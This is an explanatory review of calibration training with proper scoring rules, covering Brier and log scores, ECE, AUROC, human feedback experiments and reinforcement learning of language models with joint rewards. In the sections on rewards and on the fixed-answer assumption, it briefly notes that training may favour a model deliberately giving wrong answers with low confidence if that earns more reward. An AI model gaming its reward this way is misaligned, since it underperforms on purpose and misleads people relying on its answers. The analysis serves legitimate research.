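# Training calibration with proper scoring rules in people and in language models

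## Calibration, scoring rules and two ways of learning from a score

Calibration training means trying to teach people or machines to state probabilities that match how often they are right. Someone who says "80% sure" on a hundred occasions is well calibrated if about eighty of those claims prove true. Most people are not well calibrated. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, reviewed the early experiments and found overconfidence in most tasks. Language models (programs such as ChatGPT that write text on request) also tend to be overconfident after ordinary training. The main tool for correcting this is a proper scoring rule, a formula that grades a stated probability against the outcome so that speakers expect their best score when they report what they believe.

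Brier proposed the best-known rule of this kind at the United States Weather Bureau in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), because existing marking schemes tempted forecasters into "playing the system" by forecasting something other than what they expected. Psychologists have used such scores since the 1970s to train people out of overconfidence, and since about 2024 AI researchers have used them as rewards when training language models. Both groups use the same formulas, but people and models learn from a score in different ways, which limits how far findings about people can predict findings about models.

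### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo enter a quiz as a team and agree on ten answers. Each then privately writes down how likely each answer is to be right.

| Answer | Result | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 60% | 90% | 80% |
| 2 | right | 60% | 90% | 80% |
| 3 | right | 60% | 90% | 80% |
| 4 | right | 60% | 90% | 80% |
| 5 | wrong | 60% | 90% | 80% |
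| 6 | right | 60% | 70% | 40% |
| 7 | right | 60% | 70% | 40% |
| 8 | wrong | 60% | 70% | 40% |
| 9 | wrong | 60% | 70% | 40% |
| 10 | wrong | 60% | 70% | 40% |

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct, regardless of stated confidence. Here it is 60% for all three. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. Ada is perfectly calibrated, since she said 60% ten times and got six answers right, but nobody could use her numbers to decide which answers to trust. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, give the similar example of a doctor who puts the chance of a boy at 50% before every birth.

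Ada lacks discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (some papers call it resolution). Ben has some, since he got four of his five 90% answers right and only two of his five 70% answers. But his average confidence is 80% and his accuracy is 60%, so he is overconfident by 20 points. An underconfident speaker's accuracy is higher than their average confidence. Cleo separates the answers exactly as Ben does, but states confidence levels that match how often the answers at each level are right.

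Sanders (1963), who studied weather forecasts by instructors and students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described these as two parts of one job. The forecaster sorts occasions into groups by likelihood, then labels each group with a probability. Ben and Cleo differ only in their labels. A statistician who had seen enough of Ben's record could correct his labels, reading "90%" as 80% and "70%" as 40%. Zhu and Ebert point out that no such correction can improve the sorting. Engineers make the same kind of correction to neural networks. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that adjusting a single number after training corrected much of a network's overconfidence on most of their datasets.

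### The Brier score and the log score

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Ben's 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 on each right answer and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 on the wrong one. Averaged over the ten answers, Ada scores 0.24, Ben 0.25 and Cleo 0.20. Saying 50% every time, which expresses complete ignorance, scores 0.25 whatever the outcomes. Ben does no better than this, although he knows something about which answers are right.

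Scores in older papers can be on a different scale. Brier added up the squared errors for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are double the modern ones. His example was a set of ten rain forecasts that scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so forecasting 30% each time would have scored 0.42. On the modern scale, those scores would be 0.095 and 0.21.

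The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. With natural logarithms, a right answer at 90% scores ln 0.9 = −0.11 and a wrong one scores ln 0.1 = −2.30. Scores closer to zero are better, though many machine-learning papers flip the sign and minimize the result. Ada averages −0.673, Ben −0.705 and Cleo −0.587. Under this rule, Ben does slightly worse than a constant 50%, which scores −0.693, and about a third of his total loss comes from his fifth answer. If he had said 99% there, his loss on that answer would have been 4.61, and at 100% it would have been infinite, whereas the Brier penalty for one answer never exceeds 1.

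### Splitting the Brier score

One number cannot show why Ben did badly. Murphy, in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), split the Brier score into three parts that can. The method is to group the answers by stated confidence and compare each group's label with its record:

Brier score = c(1 − c) + Σ (nₖ/N)(qₖ − cₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(cₖ − c)²

Here N is the number of answers, c is the share of them that were right, nₖ is the number in group k, qₖ is the confidence stated for that group and cₖ is the share of the group that was right. The term c(1 − c) is the base-rate part, which depends only on how often the answers were right. The term with qₖ is the calibration part, which penalizes stated confidence that differs from the share of the group that was right. The subtracted term is the discrimination part, which rewards groups whose share of right answers differs from the overall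 share.

For Ben, the base-rate part is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. His 90% group is off by 0.1 and his 70% group by 0.3, so the calibration part is the average of the squared errors, 0.01 and 0.09, which is 0.05. His groups were right 80% and 40% of the time, each 0.2 away from the overall 60%, so his credit is 0.2² = 0.04. His total is 0.24 + 0.05 − 0.04 = 0.25. Cleo has the same credit and a calibration part of zero. For Ada, both the credit and the calibration part are zero. The log score splits into three parts similarly.

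The base-rate part is usually the largest part of a Brier score. In a worked example by Kolassa, 64 forecasts have a Brier score of 0.199, which is 0.249 for the base rate plus 0.012 for miscalibration minus 0.061 for discrimination. Comparing raw scores across different sets of questions can therefore be badly misleading. In *External Correspondence*, Yates (1982) imagines two doctors diagnosing a disease. The first has a Brier score of 0.13, and 10% of her patients have the disease. The second has a worse score, 0.23, but 45% of his patients have it. After subtracting the base-rate part from each score, Yates found that the second doctor was more skilled.

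Forecasters in weather or medicine don't control the base rate c, but when the event is "my answer is right", c is the speaker's own accuracy. For quizzes in which people choose between two answers, Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest calling the c(1 − c) part of the Brier score "knowledge". With free answers it is an odd measure of knowledge, because it is largest at 50% accuracy and falls to zero at both 0% and 100%. A speaker who gets everything wrong and says 0% each time has a perfect Brier score, so a Brier score for confidence means little unless accuracy is reported with it.

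### Expected calibration error and AUROC

Most recent papers on language models also report two measures that each isolate one property. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after the researcher groups answers by stated confidence:

ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) |cₖ − qₖ|

In this formula qₖ is the average confidence in the group. Ben's gaps are 0.1 and 0.3, so his ECE is 0.20. *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014) used ten groups, or bins, and many later papers do the same. The psychologists Adams and Adams used the same weighted average in 1961 and called it the "mean absolute discrepancy score".

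ECE has two weaknesses. A speaker can bring it to zero without knowing anything about individual answers by repeating the overall success rate, as Ada did. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) makes the general point that calibrated forecasts are easy to produce if they don't have to carry any information. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a fourth player, Dan, gives 40% to answers 1–5 and 80% to answers 6–10. His average confidence is 60%, so his ECE is zero with one wide bin, but 0.40 with ten bins. *Calibrate* (2022) shows that the choice of bins can drastically change a plot of confidence against accuracy.

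AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It comes from signal detection and medical testing. *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* (1982) explains that it equals the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient is ranked as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one. For confidence, it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The quiz has 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Ben gives the right answer higher confidence in 12 pairs, equal confidence in 10 and lower confidence in 2, so his AUROC is (12 + 10/2)/24 = 17/24, or 0.71.

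| Measure | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Average confidence | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Log score (nearer zero is better) | −0.673 | −0.705 | −0.587 |
| Calibration part of Brier | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Discrimination part of Brier | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| AUROC (0.5 means no discrimination) | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

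AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so Ben and Cleo tie. Unlike Murphy's discrimination part, it shows whether confidence tends to be higher on right answers or on wrong ones. Dan gets the same discrimination credit as Cleo, 0.04, because Murphy's formula squares the differences, but his AUROC is 0.29.

### Why figures for people and models do not line up

In most laboratory studies, a person chooses between two answers and then states a confidence between 50% and 100%. Lichtenstein and colleagues give the example of asking whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur. They contrast this with the open question "What is absinthe?", where any confidence from 0 to 100% makes sense. In 1976 they knew of only one calibration study that had used open questions. Language models are more often given open questions. The model writes an answer and then a number, such as 0.7, for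 the chance that the answer is right. Researchers call this number verbalized confidence.

The two formats give different overconfidence scores for the same state of mind. A person who guesses every answer and claims certainty will be about 50 points overconfident on a two-option quiz, since about half the guesses will be right. A model that does the same with open questions can be nearly 100 points overconfident. The format can also hide discrimination. Stone and Opel describe a doctor who puts the chance of a boy at either 75% or 25%. On the full scale, those judgments distinguish likely boys from likely girls. If the doctor must instead name a sex and state a confidence in it, the stated confidence is 75% every time, and measured discrimination is zero.

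Question difficulty also complicates comparisons of calibration. Stone and Opel report that people are typically overconfident on questions where 50–70% of answers are correct and underconfident on questions where 80–100% are correct. A change in calibration within one study, on questions of similar difficulty, is therefore much more reliable evidence than a difference in ECE between studies.

### What people receive as feedback

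Psychologists have tried to improve these numbers by giving people several kinds of feedback. Outcome feedback tells people whether each answer was right. Calibration feedback shows them how often they were right at each level of confidence, or how overconfident they were. It is one kind of performance feedback, which can also cover discrimination or the overall score. Environmental feedback gives people information about the subject matter of the task. For example, a doctor might be told that high fever goes with pneumonia.

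Stone and Opel's experiment illustrates the two ways of learning. Students judged from slides which of two periods a work of art came from. One group then received personal graphs of their calibration on 100 slides and two to five minutes of individual advice, mainly about avoiding extreme probabilities. Another group heard a half-hour lecture on art history.

If someone says 70% and turns out to be wrong, that alone does not show that 70% was a bad estimate. Only a tally over many answers can show it, and with outcome feedback the learner has to keep the tally. Task information can change a calibration score without changing how anyone uses probabilities. In a 1962 experiment by Oskamp, which Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, students judged from personality-test profiles whether hospital patients were psychiatric or medical cases. Students who learned diagnostic rules cut their average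 calibration gap from 0.17 to 0.10, as their accuracy rose from 67% to 73% and their average confidence stayed at 78%. Students who received calibration training ended with a similar gap, down from 0.15 to 0.11, but their accuracy stayed at 68% and their average confidence fell from 78% to 74%.

### How a reward changes a language model

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens. It picks each token at random, with probabilities that depend on its weights, which are millions or billions of internal numbers. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights so that replies with a high reward become more likely. In a common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes a group of replies to the same question and a program scores each one. Training then raises the probability of tokens in replies that score above the group's average and lowers it for tokens in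 replies that score below. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) used groups of 32 replies.

The choice of reward decides whether confidence matters. Correctness-only training pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A joint reward also scores the confidence, and Damani and colleagues use the simplest form, which subtracts the Brier score from the payment for correctness. Here are both rewards for four imaginary replies to one question:

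| Reply | Correctness-only reward | Compared with average | Joint reward | Compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 90% confident | 1 | +0.50 | 0.99 | +0.77 |
| Right, 50% confident | 1 | +0.50 | 0.75 | +0.53 |
| Wrong, 90% confident | 0 | −0.50 | −0.81 | −1.03 |
| Wrong, 20% confident | 0 | −0.50 | −0.04 | −0.26 |

When training rewards only correctness, stated confidence does not affect the reward, and an unsure model loses nothing by guessing. The joint reward penalizes confident errors most. Training can also reward the confidence score alone, but *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) warns that this may improve calibration but reduce accuracy.

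In standard GRPO, every token of a reply shares the same credit, as *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) notes. The right answer at 50% in the table scores above average, so training makes the number 50% more likely along with the answer, although 90% would have earned more. Training also works only on what the model writes, so it can't reward a confidence of 35% if the model never states one. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that stated confidences cluster around a few values and that the clustering persists through training.

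### Reading a score and optimizing for one

A person who receives a score has to work out what to change. A Brier score of 0.25 could belong to Ben, who should lower his numbers, or to someone who always says 50% and needs to start distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. Even more specific feedback may not be enough. Sieck and Arkes asked people to predict jurors' attitudes from five cues and found that neither outcome feedback nor plain calibration feedback reduced their overconfidence, but an enhanced form of calibration feedback did. When calibration feedback works, the improvement can be sudden. *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (Benson and Önkal, 1992) reports that all of the improvement from calibration feedback came between the second and third of four sessions, which looks more like people adopting a new rule than improving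 gradually with practice.

When a language model is trained, nobody has to interpret the score, because the training algorithm uses it to update the weights. Damani and colleagues found that both the correctness and calibration parts of the reward rose smoothly during training. But the algorithm has no access to what the researchers intended, so if deliberately answering wrongly with low confidence earns a higher reward than trying to answer correctly, training will make that more likely too.

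The amount of practice also differs. Benson and Önkal's subjects made 220 forecasts each, while Damani and colleagues scored 640,000 replies to 20,000 questions in one training run.

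## What a proper scoring rule guarantees in theory

The Brier and log scores are both strictly proper, so a speaker who reports anything other than their true belief has a worse expected score. The proofs rest on assumptions that people often violate, and they don't show how quickly anyone could learn from the score.

### Why honest reports score best

Let p be the probability that a speaker believes and q the probability they report. The speaker expects to be right with probability p, for a Brier penalty of (1 − q)², and wrong with probability 1 − p, for a penalty of q². The expected penalty is

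p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term p(1 − p) does not depend on the report q. The other term, (q − p)², is zero when the report equals the belief p and positive otherwise. The best report is therefore q = p, and any other report raises the expected penalty by (q − p)².

The expected log score is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope as q changes is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which simplifies to (p − q)/(q(1 − q)). The slope is positive while q is below p and negative once q is above p, so the score peaks at q = p. The cost of misreporting is the score at the peak minus the score at q:

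p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Here are both costs for someone who believes 70%:

| Report | Expected Brier cost | Expected log cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 60% | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 70% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 90% | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.78 |
| 100% | 0.09 | infinite |

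If a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely, reporting 50% or 90% instead raises the expected Brier loss by the same amount, because both are equally far from 70%. The expected log loss rises almost twice as much for 90% as for 50%. Reporting 99% rather than 90% roughly doubles the increase in Brier loss and multiplies the increase in log loss by about five.

Many natural scoring rules are not proper. Suppose a student reports a probability q that their answer is right, and the quiz gives q points if it is right and 1 − q if it is wrong. If the student actually believes the probability is p, their expected score is (1 − p) + q(2p − 1). This rises with q whenever p is above 50%, so the best report is then 100%. Bickel (2010), in *Scoring Rules and Decision Analysis Education*, points out that ordinary multiple-choice exams have the same defect. A student who is 85% sure and one who is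 51% sure tick the same box and get the same mark.

There are infinitely many proper rules, and *Eliciting Beliefs* (Armantier and Treich, 2010) gives a general recipe for constructing them. The recipe starts with any curve that bends upward between 0 and 1. If the speaker reports q, the payment is set by the straight line that touches the curve at q. The speaker receives the line's height at 1 if the answer is right and its height at 0 if it is wrong. The expected payment is therefore the line's height at p, the probability the speaker actually believes. Because the line never rises above the curve and meets it only at q, the speaker maximizes the expected payment by reporting p. The curve q² − q + 1 produces a version of the Brier score.

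The choice among these rules matters less for calibration than one might expect. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2025) proved that if a forecasting method's calibration error shrinks to zero under the Brier score, it also does so under every other bounded proper rule. The result does not cover the log score, which is unbounded.

In these proofs, p is the speaker's own belief, which may be wrong. Someone who is 80% confident and right 70% of the time is honest in reporting 80%, but still loses points. Replacing p with their true success rate gives the loss, (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01 per question. The guarantee is only that they have no reason to lie. Calibration training also requires learners to notice the loss and change what they believe.

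### How many questions a learner needs

A loss of 0.01 per question is hard to notice. Suppose the learner says 80% every time but is right 70% of the time, and a teacher works out what 70% would have scored on the same questions. Saying 80% does better by 0.05 on each right answer (a penalty of 0.04 against 0.09) and worse by 0.15 on each wrong one (0.64 against 0.49), so the average loss is 0.3 × 0.15 − 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.01. The difference in score changes by 0.20 between a right answer and a wrong one, so its standard deviation is 0.20 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.092, which is nine times the average loss. Over n questions the standard error is 0.092/√n, and the loss is twice the standard error only when n reaches about 336.

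Few learners get such a helpful comparison. If they see only their own average score, they need about 3,000 questions to distinguish 0.22 from the 0.21 that a report of 70% would earn in the long run. The log score is not much more informative than the Brier score, since learners who have the teacher's comparison still need about 308 questions with it.

The gap between confidence and accuracy becomes visible much sooner. It is 10 points wide, and the standard error of the share of right answers is 0.46/√n, so about 84 questions are enough to detect it. Showing that 70% was the better report takes four times as many, because 80% earns a better Brier score than 70% whenever more than 75% of the answers are right. We therefore have to rule out success rates above 75%, only 5 points from the truth, whereas showing overconfidence only requires ruling out 80%, and halving the distance quadruples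 the number of questions needed.

These figures favor the learner because they assume independent questions that all carry the same confidence. The 220 forecasts that each of Benson and Önkal's subjects made would be enough to reveal a 10-point gap, but not through the Brier score. This is a reason to expect people to learn more from calibration feedback than from a score alone. The noise matters much less when training a model. If the 640,000 replies in Damani and colleagues' training run were independent, averaging over them would shrink the noise to roughly 0.0001.

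### Why not score calibration directly?

Expected calibration error is not a proper score, and learners graded on it can improve their grade by misreporting. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example, simplified here to round numbers. A forecaster predicts 100 fair coin flips, then 100 events that are certain not to happen, then 100 that are certain to happen. Honest reports are 50%, 0% and 100%. If 54 of the flips happen to land heads, the honest forecaster's 50% group is off by 4 points.

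A strategic forecaster can hide this miscalibration by saying 50% for eight of the events that cannot happen. The 50% group then has 54 successes in 108 forecasts, so the calibration error is zero. But the Brier score gets worse, because each of the eight false reports adds 0.25 to the total penalty, which raises the average over all 300 forecasts from 0.083 to 0.090.

Haghtalab and colleagues found that all the existing calibration measures they examined were far from truthful when forecasters make predictions one at a time and see each outcome. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in this setting, any measure that reliably separates calibrated from miscalibrated forecasters will sometimes reward a false report. The reward can be extremely small, however, and adding a squared-error term with a small weight to a suitable measure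 makes honest reporting very nearly optimal. Gokul and colleagues also note that exact truthfulness is possible when a grader scores all the forecasts as one batch, the setting of *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025). For most training purposes, it is simpler to use a proper score as the incentive and keep calibration error for measuring the result.

### Risk aversion, outside stakes and prizes for rank

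The proofs assume that speakers care only about getting the highest average score. Someone who dislikes risk will accept a lower average for a less variable score. At 50%, the Brier and log scores are the same whether the answer is right or wrong, so risk-averse people move their reports toward 50%. Armantier and Treich proved that this happens under every proper rule with that symmetry. For example, suppose someone values a payment by its square root, and the payment is one unit minus the Brier penalty. If they believe an answer is 70% likely to be right, their best report is about 65%, and if they believe it is 90% likely, their best report is about 83%.

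In an experiment on rolls of two ten-sided dice, Armantier and Treich found that people's reported probabilities were more biased when the scoring rule paid more, and less biased but noisier when the payments were hypothetical. Some people also report exactly 50% when they hold a moderate belief. Offerman and Palley (2016), in *Lossed in translation*, show that loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, can explain both this and the general pull toward the middle. Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues, in *A truth serum for non-Bayesians*, propose measuring each person's attitude to risk and correcting their reports for it.

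Another remedy is to pay in chances of winning a fixed prize. Under the binarized scoring rule, a report of q wins the prize with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens and 1 − q² if it doesn't. Anyone who wants the best chance of the prize should then report honestly, however much they dislike risk. *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) tested this on students who were told the probability that a red urn had been selected, so the honest report was known. Students who saw the exact chances of winning for each report often gave false reports that leaned toward 50%. When the researchers withheld those chances, false reports were much rarer and showed no systematic lean. The team's earlier working paper, *Belief Elicitation*, puts the error rate among students who saw the chances above 40% and the share of consistently truthful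 participants at 15%.

Part of the problem is that false reports cost students so little. A student who knows the chance is 80% wins 84% of the time by reporting 80% and 83% of the time by reporting 70%. With an $8 prize, the false report costs 8 cents on average. Some students also misunderstood the incentives, since a calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning removed the lean toward 50%, although false reports remained common. It may therefore be better to tell learners that honesty earns the best score than to show them the full payment table.

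An outside stake in the event can also distort reports. Suppose an employee will get a bonus if a project finishes on time and is also paid for forecasting whether it will. A risk-averse employee should report too low a probability, because a lower report pays more if the bonus is lost. Armantier and Treich found this effect in their experiment too. They also let people bet on the event, which allowed people to use the forecast as a hedge. In theory, the best report is then the same across a range of beliefs, so it can't be used to tell where in that range a person's belief lies.

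Prizes for rank encourage forecasters to report probabilities that are too extreme. Suppose two forecasters both believe an event has a 70% chance, and the one with the better score wins a prize. If both report 70%, they tie, and each has a 50% chance of the prize. If one reports 80% instead, that forecaster wins if the event happens, which both believe has a 70% chance. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) shows that forecasters who want to beat a rival should typically exaggerate toward 0 or 100%. A training program with a leaderboard could therefore teach overconfidence even if it used a proper scoring rule.

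How much these failures matter depends on the setting. Bickel grades exams with the log score and calculates that students should report probabilities within 3 percentage points of their true beliefs, as long as no single question counts for too much of the course grade. Bickel also found no sign in the class data that competition for grades was a significant problem.

### A score designed for teaching

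A proper scoring rule removes a reason to misstate one's confidence, but its scores can still be confusing. Greenberg (2018) makes this argument in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, drawing on experience building an online training program, Calibrate Your Judgment, with the funder Open Philanthropy. Users of the program answer a question, state their confidence and immediately receive points. Greenberg wants learners to see at a glance whether they did well, and doesn't want a single bad answer to ruin a long record.

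The standard rules do poorly on these criteria. Higher Brier scores are worse, and a common rescaled version, the quadratic score, gives positive points to someone who put only 30% on the correct option. The usual log score is never positive. Greenberg also suspects that a few of its very large losses could make learners too timid.

The proposed solution, which Greenberg calls a Practical scoring rule, starts from any proper score S in which higher is better. It subtracts what a random guesser would have earned for the same outcome, then rescales the result so that the best possible answer earns a chosen maximum:

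Points = M × [S(q, outcome) − S(r, outcome)] / [S(m, right) − S(r, right)]

Here M is the maximum number of points, r is the chance of guessing correctly at random and m is the highest confidence that the program allows. The program uses the log score with M = 10 and m = 99%. On a question with two options, a right answer earns 10 × ln(2q)/ln(1.98) points and a wrong one earns 10 × ln(2(1 − q))/ln(1.98), which is negative:

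| Stated confidence | Points if right | Points if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 2.7 | −3.3 |
| 70% | 4.9 | −7.5 |
| 80% | 6.9 | −13.4 |
| 90% | 8.6 | −23.6 |
| 99% | 10 | −57.3 |

The rule stays proper because the subtracted amounts and the scaling factor do not depend on the report. A learner who is right 70% of the time gains an average of 1.2 points per question by saying 70% and loses an average of about 1 point by saying 90%. The guarantee holds only for beliefs between r and m, so someone who is 99.9% sure has to say 99%.

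Greenberg gave up proper scoring rules for questions that ask for a range of numbers, partly because learners could lose points even when their range contained the true value, which confused users in testing. The replacement rules fix this, but they don't guarantee that an honest range earns the best expected score.

Bickel, by contrast, thinks infinite penalties teach a valuable lesson. Students in Bickel's course who put 0% on the right answer in the midterm must drop the class or receive an F, although they can ask in advance for any zero to be replaced by a small number of their choice. Neither view is based on a controlled comparison. Greenberg relies on user testing and an analogy with animal learning, where faster rewards work better. Only experiments on different kinds of feedback can show whether friendlier points produce better calibration.

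### Is calibration the right thing to train?

Some statisticians and philosophers have questioned whether calibration is a sensible goal. Their argument concerns coherent forecasters, whose probabilities obey the laws of probability. Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that a coherent forecaster who learns from each outcome expects to be well calibrated, however foolish their beliefs. Seidenfeld (1985) concluded in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* that long-run calibration gives no reason to prefer one coherent forecaster to another, since each is sure in advance of being well calibrated.

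Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, added that, without outcome feedback, coherent people should expect to be calibrated only if they regard the events as independent. Suppose a forecaster gives one party an 80% chance in each of 20 similar districts. A national swing could decide most of them together, so the forecaster could reasonably expect the share of districts the party wins to be far from 80%. Kadane and Lichtenstein suggested that efforts to train people to be calibrated may be misplaced.

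A related result appears to rule out the most obvious kind of correction. Someone who gives each of five horses a 20% chance of winning a race might learn that events they call 20% happen only 15% of the time. If they change every 20% to 15%, the five chances add up to 75%, although one of the horses must win. Kadane and Fischhoff (2013) generalize this example in *A cautionary note on global recalibration*. If a correction depends only on the number stated, and both the old and new numbers obey the laws of probability, then the correction must leave every number unchanged.

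Expecting to be calibrated doesn't make a person calibrated. A coherent person can be badly misinformed, and a poor record is evidence of this. *The calibration question* proposes that such a person may blame bad luck, but must also consider that their knowledge may be inadequate. Bad luck becomes a less plausible explanation as the poor record gets longer.

Most people are not coherent, so their stated numbers may not be true probabilities. Kadane and Fischhoff conclude that improving the original judgments is better than correcting them with a formula, and they recommend prompt, clear feedback and incentives for candor. Their theorem also has an exception for corrections that depend on what the event is. For example, a forecaster who overpredicts rain can lower the chance of rain and raise the chance of dry weather. Confidence in one's own answers looks similar, because the event is always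 "my answer is right", so an overconfident person can lower that probability and raise the probability of being wrong.

Calibration is also useful to listeners, regardless of how the speaker sees it. Foster and Hart proved that calibration under all bounded proper rules is equivalent to a guarantee for people who act on the forecasts. Suppose a farmer covers the crops whenever the forecast chance of frost is above 30%, the best policy if the forecasts are accurate. If the forecasts are calibrated, the farmer would not have done better in the long run by responding differently to any particular forecast, such as by leaving the crops uncovered whenever the forecast was 40%. The guarantee holds for every listener, whatever they stand to gain or lose. This is a good reason to train calibration, although calibrated forecasts can still carry little information, like Ada's constant 60%.

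### The assumption that the answer is fixed

All the proofs above assume that the speaker cannot change p. Armantier and Treich explicitly assume that the person reporting a probability has no influence over the event. This is reasonable for a weather forecaster, and for a learner who states a confidence in an answer that someone else has already recorded. It fails when the event is "my answer is right" and the speaker also chooses the answer. A language model trained to raise its average reward has no bonus to insure and no ranking prize to win, but it often writes both the answer and the confidence. The proofs still show that it should report p honestly for whichever answer it gives, but not that it should give the answer most likely to be right.

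## Experiments comparing kinds of feedback given to people

Researchers have used scoring rules in experiments both to pay people and to give them feedback. Paying people by their score changes the probabilities they report, but there is little evidence that it improves their judgment. Showing people only their score has rarely helped. Graphs and summaries of a person's calibration have helped more often, although some of the gains may come from people simply reporting less extreme probabilities.

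### Paying people by a score

Fischer (1982), in *Scoring-rule feedback and the overconfidence syndrome in subjective probability forecasting*, asked people to predict the first-year college grades of 40 other students from their gender, SAT scores and high-school grades. Some participants earned money according to a truncated log score, which limits the penalty for a confident error. These participants were much less likely to give very high or very low probabilities, and their log scores were much better. But their forecasts came no closer to those of a statistical model, and Fischer concluded that the pay had only deterred them from giving very small probabilities.

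The better log scores are therefore weak evidence of better judgment. A forecaster who never gives a probability below 10% avoids the largest losses without knowing anything more about the students.

Similar people can also give different forecasts under two different proper rules. In *On eliciting beliefs in strategic games*, Palfrey and Wang (2009) had 48 Princeton students watch replays of a simple two-player game and forecast whether a player's next move would be Green or Red. A third of the students earned money by the log score, a third by a quadratic score (the Brier score turned into a payment), and a third by a linear score, which pays in proportion to the probability given to the actual move and is not proper. The log score has no lower limit, so all forecasts had to be between 10% and 90%.

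| Payment rule | Average distance from 50% | Forecasts at the 10% or 90% limit | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 10.2 points | 2.5% | 0.31 |
| Quadratic | 16.4 points | 19.6% | 0.30 |
| Linear (not proper) | 19.4 points | 33.2% | −0.17 |

The linear rule produced the most extreme forecasts, as theory predicts. The difference between the two proper rules is more surprising, since both reward the same honest report. The size of the penalties may explain it. Under the log rule, a student who raised a forecast from 50% to 90% gained 0.26 points if it was right and lost 0.72 if it was wrong. Under the quadratic rule, the gain was 0.24 and the loss 0.56.

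The calibration slope measures how closely the frequency of a move followed the forecasts. A slope of 1 means perfect calibration, and 0 means the forecasts carried no information. Under both proper rules, when the forecast was 10 percentage points higher, the move was only about 3 points more frequent. The estimates are rough, but they don't suggest that the students who stayed closer to 50% understood the game any better.

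### Showing people their scores

Early studies disagreed about whether people learn from seeing their scores. Önkal and Muradoğlu (1995), in *Effects of feedback on probabilistic forecasts of stock prices*, report that Staël von Holstein and Fischer found no effect on performance, while Kidd found in a 1973 conference paper that scores could help.

*Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (Martin and Mandel, 2025) reports the largest test, two experiments with 610 and 871 participants. It used the Practical rule, which Greenberg designed to be easy to learn from. Participants chose which of two cities had the larger population and stated their confidence. One feedback group learned after each question whether they were right and saw their percentage correct after each block of questions. The other feedback group received the same information, plus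 Practical points after each question and a summary of their over- or underconfidence after each block. Neither group's calibration improved relative to a control group. People who scored higher on a measure of open-minded thinking were better calibrated, but they did not improve more.

This result suggests that friendlier points are not enough to teach calibration. People received the points along with other feedback, so the experiments did not test the points alone, but if the combination did not help, the points alone probably wouldn't either. The summaries also showed people directly how overconfident they were, so they did not have to work it out from noisy scores.

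Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2023) got more encouraging results in a smaller study, *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*. They trained business students with an app and had 153 of them make 52 forecasts about college football over 11 weeks. The more challenging version of the training, which took less than 30 minutes, modestly reduced overconfidence and improved calibration. The study was exploratory and relied on matching similar participants, so it is weaker evidence than Martin and Mandel's two larger experiments. Martin and Mandel note that the methods with proven benefits usually involve intensive sessions with an experienced instructor.

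### Showing people their calibration

Benson and Önkal had subjects pick the winners of 55 college football games a week for four weeks and state their confidence in each pick. Before each of the last three sessions, one group saw how the previous games had ended. Other groups received feedback on their calibration, on their discrimination, or on a different breakdown of the Brier score into average bias, the difference in confidence between right and wrong picks, and random noise. Calibration feedback improved calibration and reduced overconfidence. Outcome feedback had very little effect, and the other two kinds did hardly any better.

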